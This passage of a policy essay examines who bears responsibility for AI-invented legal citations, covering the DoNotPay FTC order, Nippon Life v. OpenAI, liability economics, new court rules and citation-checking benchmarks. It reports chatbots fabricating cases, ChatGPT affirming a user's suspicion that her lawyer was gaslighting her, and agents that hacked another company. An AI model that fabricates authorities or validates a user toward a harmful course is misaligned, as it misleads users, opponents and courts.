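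More recent tests cover general models. Liu and colleagues tested the default models in the free version of ChatGPT, which many self-represented litigants probably use, and found no steady fall in invented citations up to late 2025. The October 2026 test of missing authority also found frequent wrong picks. Neither study retested the commercial research tools, so published evidence doesn't show whether those have improved as much as their makers suggest.

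### Attempts to hold developers responsible

The clearest American penalty on a company was for its advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, charged that the company had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its quality. The commission approved a final order 5–0 on January 16, 2025 (FTC, 2025). The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. According to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the company settled without admitting or denying the charges.

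DoNotPay paid less than twice the $110,204 that a judge ordered two lawyers to pay in *Couvrette* over three briefs. The order against DoNotPay restricts what the company may advertise, so it could still sell an unreliable legal chatbot without violating the order if it made no promises about the product.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, an insurer is trying to make a developer pay for what a user did with its chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed away the right to reopen it. A year later her lawyer told her the settlement was final. According to the insurer, she uploaded his letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT said he was, and she fired him.

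ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, according to the complaint, Dela Torre then used ChatGPT to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and started a second lawsuit when the court turned her down. Nippon wants $10.3 million from OpenAI. Nippon Life (2026) accuses the company of interfering with the settlement contract, practicing law without a license and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process.

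In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI added that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and was responsible for her own arguments, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot. OpenAI is doing what Elish described by shifting responsibility to the nearest human.

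Nippon replied that under product liability law a company is responsible for its tool. It also cited OpenAI's description of its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal in an incident where they hacked another company. Nippon says this contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a system that only predicts words. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. Those positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without knowing anything, but it is harder for OpenAI to explain why a tool with no legal skill should draft motions.

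The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. Even if Nippon wins, the ruling may have little bearing on invented cases. Kalish mentions one fabricated citation among more than 60 filings, and the insurer mainly objects that ChatGPT encouraged a hopeless lawsuit.

A broader bill, introduced in New York's legislature in April 2025, would make a chatbot's owner liable for damage caused when the chatbot impersonates certain licensed professionals. Users could sue the owner directly, and the owner could not avoid liability by disclosing that the chatbot isn't human, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* and JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. A committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) supported the bill. Critics objected that it reached far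 beyond impersonation. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins.

The bill did not pass. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that senators amended it on May 26, 2026, and sent it back to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5. Roy (2026) reported the end of the year's session the same day in *Legislature concludes for '26*.

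### Why developers are hard to reach

Disclaimers are the most visible obstacle to suing developers. A user who accepts terms of service that forbid relying on ChatGPT for legal advice will struggle to sue over bad legal advice. But a disclaimer binds only the people who agreed to it, which doesn't include an opponent who spends ten hours looking for invented cases. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) adds that a manufacturer cannot use a disclaimer to escape liability for a defective design that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. The *Nippon* complaint uses OpenAI's ban on legal reliance as evidence that the company knew about the risk and chose to change its terms instead of its product.

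It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answer is a product at all. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have generally been reluctant to extend them to ideas and information. The Stanford article argues that they should apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI promoted its ability to pass the bar exam and could have built it to refuse to draw conclusions about a particular person's case. The article acknowledges that no court had yet applied product liability law to generative AI in this setting.

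Even if a chatbot counted as a product, a strict liability claim would face two further problems. False citations mostly cost people money, and in many states strict product liability covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses. The harm also occurs only if somebody chooses to file the text. OpenAI relies heavily on this point, and a judge could well agree that the real cause is a lawyer who ignored a plain duty to check. The argument is weaker for a self-represented person who didn't know the text needed checking.

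The Stanford article suggests limiting the litigation that might follow by making developers liable only for failing to install reasonable controls. A court could then judge a chatbot's design once and apply the result to every user. If developers were liable for everything a chatbot says, every conversation could become a lawsuit.

### The economics of shared care

Some harms depend on precautions by two parties. A road accident, for example, depends on the care of both the driver and the pedestrian. Economists who study accident law add up the cost of each side's precautions and the cost of the accidents that still happen, and look for the rule that makes the total smallest. For false citations:

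total cost = developer's precautions + users' checking + harm from errors that get through

If the law penalizes only users for errors, they weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a penalty. The developer pays for its own precautions but doesn't bear the harm they would prevent, so the law gives it no reason to take them.

Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers use a chatbot to draft 100,000 briefs a year with 20 citations each, and that 30% of the drafts contain a false citation. Checking a draft by hand takes 80 minutes and costs $400, as in the earlier example. Each false citation that reaches a court costs the opponent and the court $3,000. The developer could spend $3 million a year to link every citation to the passage it relies on and withhold any citation it cannot link. That would halve the checking time and remove two-thirds of the errors. The remaining errors would mainly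 be real cases that don't support the point.

| | Checking | Design change | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links, half the lawyers check | $20m | $0 | $45m | $65m |
| No links, every lawyer checks | $40m | $0 | $0 | $40m |
| Links, half the lawyers check | $10m | $3m | $15m | $28m |
| Links, every lawyer checks | $20m | $3m | $0 | $23m |

Penalties that worked perfectly would cut the total from $65 million to $40 million. The design change would cut it further, even if half the lawyers still checked nothing, because the developer pays for it once while lawyers pay for checking 100,000 times. This result doesn't depend much on the guess about the developer's costs. Even if every lawyer already checked, links would be worth adding at a cost of up to $20 million a year.

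The cheapest outcome requires both precautions, but a $5,000 fine may not produce it. A lawyer who still believed that 30% of drafts contained errors would now check, because checking costs $200 and not checking would cost an expected $225. A lawyer who knew that the links had cut the rate to 10% would expect to lose only $75 and would not check. Better tools make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary. The fine would have to exceed about $13,300 for the second lawyer to check.

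A company may add links without legal pressure if customers will pay for them. Lawyers who check would save $200 a brief, which helps explain why LexisNexis built and advertised linked citations. The developer of a general chatbot has less commercial reason to add links, because legal work is a small part of the chatbot's use, many users pay nothing, and buyers can't easily compare error rates. In the example, moving from the first row to the third saves $40 million before the cost of the links, but $30 million of that goes to opponents and courts, who aren't the developer's customers.

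Putting all the liability on developers would leave users with no legal incentive to check, and companies might respond by refusing legal questions, including those from people who can't afford a lawyer. In theory, holding each side responsible for its own lack of reasonable care gives both the right incentives. But a court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a chatbot, and courts have far more experience deciding that for lawyers.

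### The case for holding users responsible

Many judges would say that the design of the tool is irrelevant. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, and *Commit or Abstain?* notes that courts require lawyers to read every authority they cite, whatever its source. The professional rules in most states also require lawyers to be competent and to supervise the non-lawyers who help them. If a lawyer could blame a chatbot, which has no license to revoke, the client and the judge would have nobody to hold responsible.

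Users also know how they will use an answer, and developers don't. The same answer might settle an argument between friends or go into an appeal over someone's home. For this reason, *Commit or Abstain?* argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should decide how much risk of a wrong citation is acceptable. The argument assumes that the tool's error rates are public. Magesh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no legal AI company had provided the specific information lawyers would need. They said this left lawyers with a poor choice between checking every line by hand, which loses most of the time saved, and trusting the tool without knowing how reliable it is. Requiring companies to publish test results would address this without relieving lawyers of their duty.

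Sanctions on users may even put pressure on developers. Thomson Reuters advertised one of its tools in 2024 by recalling the "horror stories where generative AI just makes things up", and publicity about punished lawyers must have helped make those stories familiar. Fear of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to pay for reliability. So far, though, there is evidence only that the companies claimed to offer it, and independent researchers found those claims exaggerated.

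The law doesn't force a choice between holding users responsible and holding developers responsible. A driver can be liable for speeding and the carmaker for faulty brakes in the same crash. In its motion, OpenAI treats Dela Torre's responsibility as a reason it has none, but a court could find that both contributed.

### Has attention moved?

If punishing users diverted attention from developers, cases against developers should have become rarer, or grown more slowly, where sanctions were most common. The simplest version of this idea doesn't fit the timeline, because recorded US decisions on false citations multiplied in 2025 and legal action against developers increased over the same period. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed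 children and deceived adults. The New York law in the title lets the state's attorney general sue companies over companion chatbots that endanger minors. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that ChatGPT's medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

Both kinds of case may have grown because more people use AI, so the timeline can't rule out some diversion of attention from developers. It does show that officials determined to pursue a developer can find the time. The cases they choose mostly involve children, health and safety. This suggests that the lack of suits over false citations is due to the size of the losses, which are usually a few thousand dollars each and spread over many people, and to the fact that the harm comes through a lawyer's use of the tool.

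An experiment could test the psychological part of the claim. Researchers would give everyone the same account of an invented citation, tell half of them that the judge fined the lawyer, and ask everyone how much responsibility the chatbot's maker bears. If people who were told about the fine assigned the maker less responsibility, the result would directly support Elish's idea in this setting. Researchers could also compare how often legislators propose rules for developers in states with strict courts and in states with lenient ones. No published study appears to have done either.

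The share of cases in which the AI tool is named is a crude measure of attention to developers. It was smaller in Vaquill's 2026 count than in Pfefferkorn's a year earlier, which would fit declining interest in the tools' developers. But Vaquill relied on the database's entries while Pfefferkorn read the court orders, and that could explain the whole difference.

LexisNexis made somewhat more modest claims about its tool in 2024 than in the previous year, although no court had penalized it. When it released the second version, it wrote that its "promise is not perfection", while repeating that its linked citations were hallucination-free. Researchers had just tested the product, customers may have complained, and the FTC was investigating or about to charge DoNotPay over similar claims. Any of these could have prompted the change.

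## Do requirements imposed before filing work better than penalties afterwards?

A fine, or a lawsuit against a developer, applies only after a false citation has reached a court. Some courts and legislatures now impose earlier duties, such as disclosing AI use or vouching for every authority in a brief, and software can check citations before filing. In the deterrence model, a user checks when the expected penalty (p × L) exceeds the cost of checking (C). An early measure can therefore help by making errors more likely to be noticed, lowering the cost of checking, or correcting what users believe about the tool.

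### Disclosure orders

Ryan Walter's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how widely American courts differ. The federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. A federal judge in northern Illinois forbids lawyers to use AI to "draft memoranda". The Illinois Supreme Court issued nonbinding advice that judges not require disclosure, but several Illinois judges require it anyway. Strench (2023) reports that the Fifth Circuit sought comments on an early proposal under which filers would have certified either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy.

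A disclosure order could remind filers to check AI output and show clerks which briefs to examine first. Suppose a court receives 100 briefs, 30 of them written with AI, and 6 of those 30 cite an invented case. Clerks have time to check 30 briefs. If they choose at random, they will find about 1.8 of the 6. If every AI user discloses, clerks can check those 30 briefs and find all 6. But people who have checked their work have less to fear from disclosing. If only 15 users disclose, and 5 of the 6 bad briefs come from users who don't, clerks who check the 15 disclosed briefs and 15 others at random will find about 1.9, which is hardly better than choosing all 30 at random.

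Some filers, such as the Texas lawyer who said his clerk had used AI without his knowledge, would also unknowingly give a wrong answer. Once most lawyers use AI for something, court clerks will learn very little from a disclosure.

Walter thinks disclosure orders have failed. He argues that Rule 11 already requires lawyers to certify their legal arguments, so another signature won't stop a lawyer reckless enough to ignore that duty, and that courts discover breaches only after filing. This reasoning is sound for reckless lawyers but weaker for ignorant ones, who might learn something from the disclosure form. Walter's evidence is the count of more than 1,500 American cases in three years, which doesn't show whether the orders work because AI use grew over the same period. He does not compare courts with and without such orders, or error rates before and after an order.

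### Rules that make signers vouch for their authorities

Florida has replaced disclosure requirements with a duty that applies whether or not the filer used AI. Several of the state's judicial circuits had adopted disclosure and certification orders. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* added one line to the statewide rule on signatures, and an accompanying order barred lower courts from imposing their own requirements.

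| | Florida | California | Texas (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule requires | Legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | No citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified" | Citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated" |
| Who must comply | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Lawyers | Lawyers and self-represented litigants |
| Disclosure of AI use | Local courts may not require it | Lawyers must disclose it to the court | Not part of the rule |
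| Time to correct without penalty | None in the new text | 21 days, even when the judge raises the problem | None in the new text |
| Status | In force since June 15, 2026 | Signed on September 30, 2026 | Published on June 26, 2026, with October 1 as the expected start |

Florida's rule has no exception for honest mistakes about whether cited authorities exist. Signers represent that a document has good grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, but their statement that the authorities exist has no such qualifier. Read literally, the rule allows sanctions against a lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot, unlike the Second Circuit's test, which requires bad faith. The lack of an exception raises the chance of a penalty once somebody notices an error.

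GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the California law, which should take effect on January 1 after its signing, like most of the state's laws. It has two weaknesses. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), a late amendment changed the requirement that a lawyer had "personally read and verified" each citation to only "personally verified". A lawyer could now argue that looking a case up is enough, which would catch an invented case but not a misdescribed one. The law also keeps California's 21-day safe harbor, under which a lawyer who withdraws the filing in time avoids a penalty under that section, even if the judge found the error.

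The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require judges to try lesser sanctions before dismissing a case, or explain why those would not work. A comment excludes disputes about how to interpret a real authority. But the draft also broadens the rule beyond AI. Under the old text, filers could be punished for groundless papers only if they also acted in bad faith or meant to harass, while under the new text groundlessness would be enough. The federal rule was changed in a similar way in 1983. Sawicki's *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (2026) reports that a Connecticut proposal would also cover lawyers and self-represented litigants, with sanctions that could end a case.

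None of these rules makes checking easier, and only California's disclosure duty helps a court notice errors. The rules mainly affect the chance of punishment after detection, and perhaps the beliefs of signers who read them. There are no outcome data yet. Florida's court said it made its change for the sake of uniformity and gave no figures on whether the local orders had reduced false citations. Researchers could test this by auditing old briefs from circuits with and without such orders.

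### Duties on firms

Delegation was the most common excuse among the sanctioned lawyers whose filings 404 Media examined, which is a reason to place duties on the firm as well as the signer. In the earlier example, an unchecked draft has a 4.5% chance of leading to a penalty, which is easy for one lawyer to ignore. But a firm that files 500 such drafts a year should expect about 22 penalties, and it can spread the cost of training and software over all 500 drafts.

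Rule 11 already makes firms share liability for their lawyers' violations. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would also require managers to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies, and lawyers to instruct and supervise assistants who use AI. A second round of public comment closed on August 6, 2026.

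The committee behind these proposals also narrowed another one. The first draft required a lawyer to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client, according to ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. The revised version requires professional judgment about how the lawyer uses the tool, but still requires the lawyer to verify cited authorities. This is probably a better use of a lawyer's time, since checking every output would take up much of the time AI saves.

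A second reader helps only if both people do the work. Suppose drafters check 70% of their papers. If a colleague independently checks 70% as well, only 9% of papers go out unchecked. If each relies on the other and both drop to 40%, 36% go out unchecked, more than the 30% with the drafter alone. Something like this happened in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where none of the four lawyers checked the citations. One of their firms already required verification, so a written policy may achieve little unless someone tests whether people follow it.

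No study has measured whether firms with such policies file fewer false citations. Half the firms in Pfefferkorn's count of AI cases had only one lawyer, so software may be their most practical option for a second check.

### How software checks a citation

A citation checker first extracts the citations, case names, quotations and legal claims from a brief. It then runs up to four tests:

1. To test whether the case exists, it looks up the volume, reporter and page in a database and compares the case name there with the name in the brief.
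2. To test a page reference, it opens the decision at that page and looks for the cited material. This works only if the database copy keeps the printed page numbers.
3. To test a quotation, it searches the decision for the same words, allowing for brackets and ellipses.
4. To test a legal claim, it uses a language model to compare the claim with the decision and estimate whether one supports the other.

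Invented cases are easier to catch because the first test has a definite answer and requires no reading. Comparing the names still matters because a working link doesn't prove that the cited case exists. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation.

A misdescribed case passes the first test because the case exists. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real defamation decision, for a rule about identifying the defamatory words. The decision doesn't address that point, but a checker has to search the whole opinion to confirm this. Another court may mention a rule only to reject it, or adopt it for narrower facts, and competent lawyers may disagree about what the decision supports.

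### What the 2026 benchmark found

Liu and colleagues built their test mainly from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots. They took 1,000 excerpts, planted errors in half, and added 300 AI-written summaries of what courts had held, most of them wrong. They tested the checkers on 390 of these items. Some checkers could search legal databases and the web, while others relied on what the model had learned in training.

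| System | Planted errors caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A few of the apparent false alarms were useful, since the software found more than ten real typing errors in the original briefs.

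Almost every system found over 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 with search also found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, while weaker models found only about half. The figure for misdescribed cases probably overstates how well the software detects them, because only 42 of the 300 AI-written summaries were correct, and a system that flagged nearly all of them would have scored well. In *Commit or Abstain?*, where the wrong holdings closely resembled the right one, the most cautious model accepted a wrong holding in 30.1% of the passages that had no right answer and rejected the right holding in 26.2% of the passages that had one.

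GPT-5 did worst on page references, catching 52.8% of the wrong ones. Better models won't fully solve this problem, because 19.9% of the decisions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener, a free database, also could not match 132 of the test's correct citations to a case. Gemini flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are wrong, compared with 6.57% of those that GPT-5.1 wrote in an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues. Because GPT-5.1's citations contain fewer errors, a larger share of the flags on them would be false. If the benchmark's false-alarm rates held for a 20-citation draft by GPT-5.1, the GPT-5 checker would flag seven or eight correct citations and the Claude checker about one. These estimates are rough because a flag may cover only part of a citation.

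Even so, the software could change a lawyer's decision about whether to check. At 4 minutes per citation, checking only the flagged ones would take about 35 minutes with GPT-5 and 9 minutes with Claude, instead of 80 minutes for the whole draft. In the earlier example, a lawyer who valued an hour at $300 would not spend time worth $400 to avoid an expected loss of $225, but would spend time worth $45 to avoid most of that loss, even if the fine stayed the same.

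A lawyer may wrongly treat a clean report as proof that the citations are sound. If a checker catches 80% of invented and mismatched citations, a 20-citation draft by GPT-5.1 will still contain at least one bad citation about 23% of the time, down from 74% without a check. The tested excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected cites more than 1,000 authorities. Newer models may do better, but nobody has published results for them on this test.

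### Checking at the moment of filing

Instead of disclosure, Walter proposes requiring a copy of every cited case with each brief. The court's filing system would match the copies to the citations and reject the brief if any were missing. In the deterrence model, this would make detection of a missing case almost certain and immediate, because it would not depend on an opponent or a clerk noticing.

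The lawyers in *Mata* gave the judge excerpts of decisions that ChatGPT had written, which contradicts Walter's argument that nobody can produce a copy of an invented case. A safer design would have the filing system look up each citation in a database that the filer doesn't control. Because free databases have gaps, the system should send unmatched citations to a person. Rejecting the brief would turn away honest filers whose cases are hard to find. Neither design would catch a real case that the brief misdescribes. Walter cites no court that has tried the idea, so its effect on filings is unknown.

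### Should Rule 11 change?

Scholars also disagree about whether Rule 11 is adequate. According to Rodriguez, the law professor Jessica Gunder argued in 2024 that the rule was poorly suited to invented cases because it excludes disputes over the exchange of evidence, has cumbersome procedures and lets filers avoid penalties through its safe harbor. Gunder expected courts to punish only people who knew that a statement was false or deliberately ignored obvious facts.

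That prediction has mostly proved wrong. Rodriguez lists more than forty cases in which federal judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11. The safe harbor has seldom mattered, because judges usually start the proceedings themselves. But Gunder was right about the rule's scope. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge could not use Rule 11 because the false citations were in discovery motions, and had to rely on other powers.

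Raymond Brescia, also a law professor, accepts that sanctions will deter some misuse but thinks preventing the worst harms may require rules that apply in advance. He favors disclosure rules partly because individual courts can adapt them quickly. But that flexibility can also lead courts to impose different duties, which is why Florida's highest court abolished the local orders there.

Rodriguez would keep Rule 11 and strengthen it. One proposed amendment removes the 21-day wait for motions about "papers containing non-existent legal authorities", so that a lawyer could no longer withdraw an invented case, pay nothing and do the same in the next brief. An opponent can already tell the judge about an invented case in an ordinary brief, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*, so Rodriguez overstates the problem by comparing the wait to a gag order. Rodriguez acknowledges, however, that an opponent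 who does this loses the chance to recover legal fees under the rule.

Removing the safe harbor for invented cases could give filers a reason to deny the error, as some lawyers kept defending doubtful arguments under the 1983 rule. Rodriguez's draft reduces this risk by letting judges consider a prompt withdrawal when they choose the sanction. It also requires anyone seeking sanctions to state under oath how they tried to find the case, which should discourage boilerplate requests like those of the 1980s.

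The scope of the exception matters more. Whether a case exists is usually quick to settle, so an exception for nonexistent cases should cause few pointless disputes. But Rodriguez's note on the amendment extends the exception to false quotations and "other false representations of law". An opponent could then seek sanctions immediately over almost any disputed reading of a case, much as under the 1983 rule, when most requests produced no sanction. The amendment's own wording is narrower and avoids most of this problem.

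Another amendment would let judges award legal fees when they start sanctions proceedings themselves. The current text allows fee awards only after a party's motion, though some judges already make them without one. In Rodriguez's table of 41 cases with sanctions, eight include fee awards, which ranged from $1,485 to $85,567.75 and were often larger than the fines. Larger sums raise L, which criminologists expect to matter less than the chance of being caught. But the prospect of recovering fees also raises p, because it gives opponents a reason to check citations.

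The same prospect of recovering fees led to more disputes under the 1983 rule. Rodriguez's version should produce fewer requests for fees because a judge could award them without being asked, but opponents would still have a reason to bill more, and the parties would still argue about the amount.

The amendment would also apply to self-represented litigants, who could owe fees far larger than the small fines most of those sanctioned so far have faced. Liu and colleagues warn that heavier sanctions may lead them to abandon AI if they have no reliable way to verify citations. They recommend court guides on checking AI output and free public access to all case law, which would make checking easier for the people who find it hardest.

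Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that verifying a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Yet Canadian courts still receive fictitious citations, mostly from people without lawyers. A free database makes checking easy, but it can't help people who don't know that a chatbot might invent a case.
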